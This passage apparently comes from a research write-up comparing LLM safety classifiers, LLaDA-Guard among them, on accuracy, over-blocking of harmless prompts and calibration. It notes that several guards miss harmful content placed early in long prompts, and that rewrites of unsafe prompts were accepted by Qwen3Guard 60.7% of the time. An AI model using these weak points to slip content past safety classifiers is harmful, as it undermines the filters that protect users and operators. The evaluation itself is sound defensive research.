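LLaDA-Guard's F1 is only negligibly higher than WildGuard's, but it blocks far fewer harmless prompts. Llama Guard 3 blocks even fewer, though it does worse overall on the six datasets. Qwen3Guard is slightly better than LLaDA-Guard at ranking texts by risk, so its lower F1 is partly due to its threshold for labeling a text unsafe.

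LLaDA-Guard's clearest advantage is more reliable confidence. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 0.088, compared with 0.138 for Qwen3Guard. This matters if a system sends uncertain cases to a person, because the system would not send cases where the guard is confident but wrong. LLaDA-Guard was also less sensitive to where the harmful part of a prompt appeared, whereas several autoregressive guards did much worse when that part came early in a long text.

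These comparisons don't show how much of the benefit comes from diffusion. An autoregressive model could also compare how likely a text is after each label, and compute the probabilities exactly in one pass per label. LLaDA-Guard needs three passes per label to estimate them. Its ability to use words on both sides of a gap may still help, particularly for finding the words responsible for a verdict. The researchers tested this by masking the most suspicious words in unsafe prompts and letting the model replace them under the label "safe". Qwen3Guard accepted 60.7% of the rewritten prompts, but a rewrite can change what the user asked for. For example, a request about causing the end of the world became one about understanding the universe.
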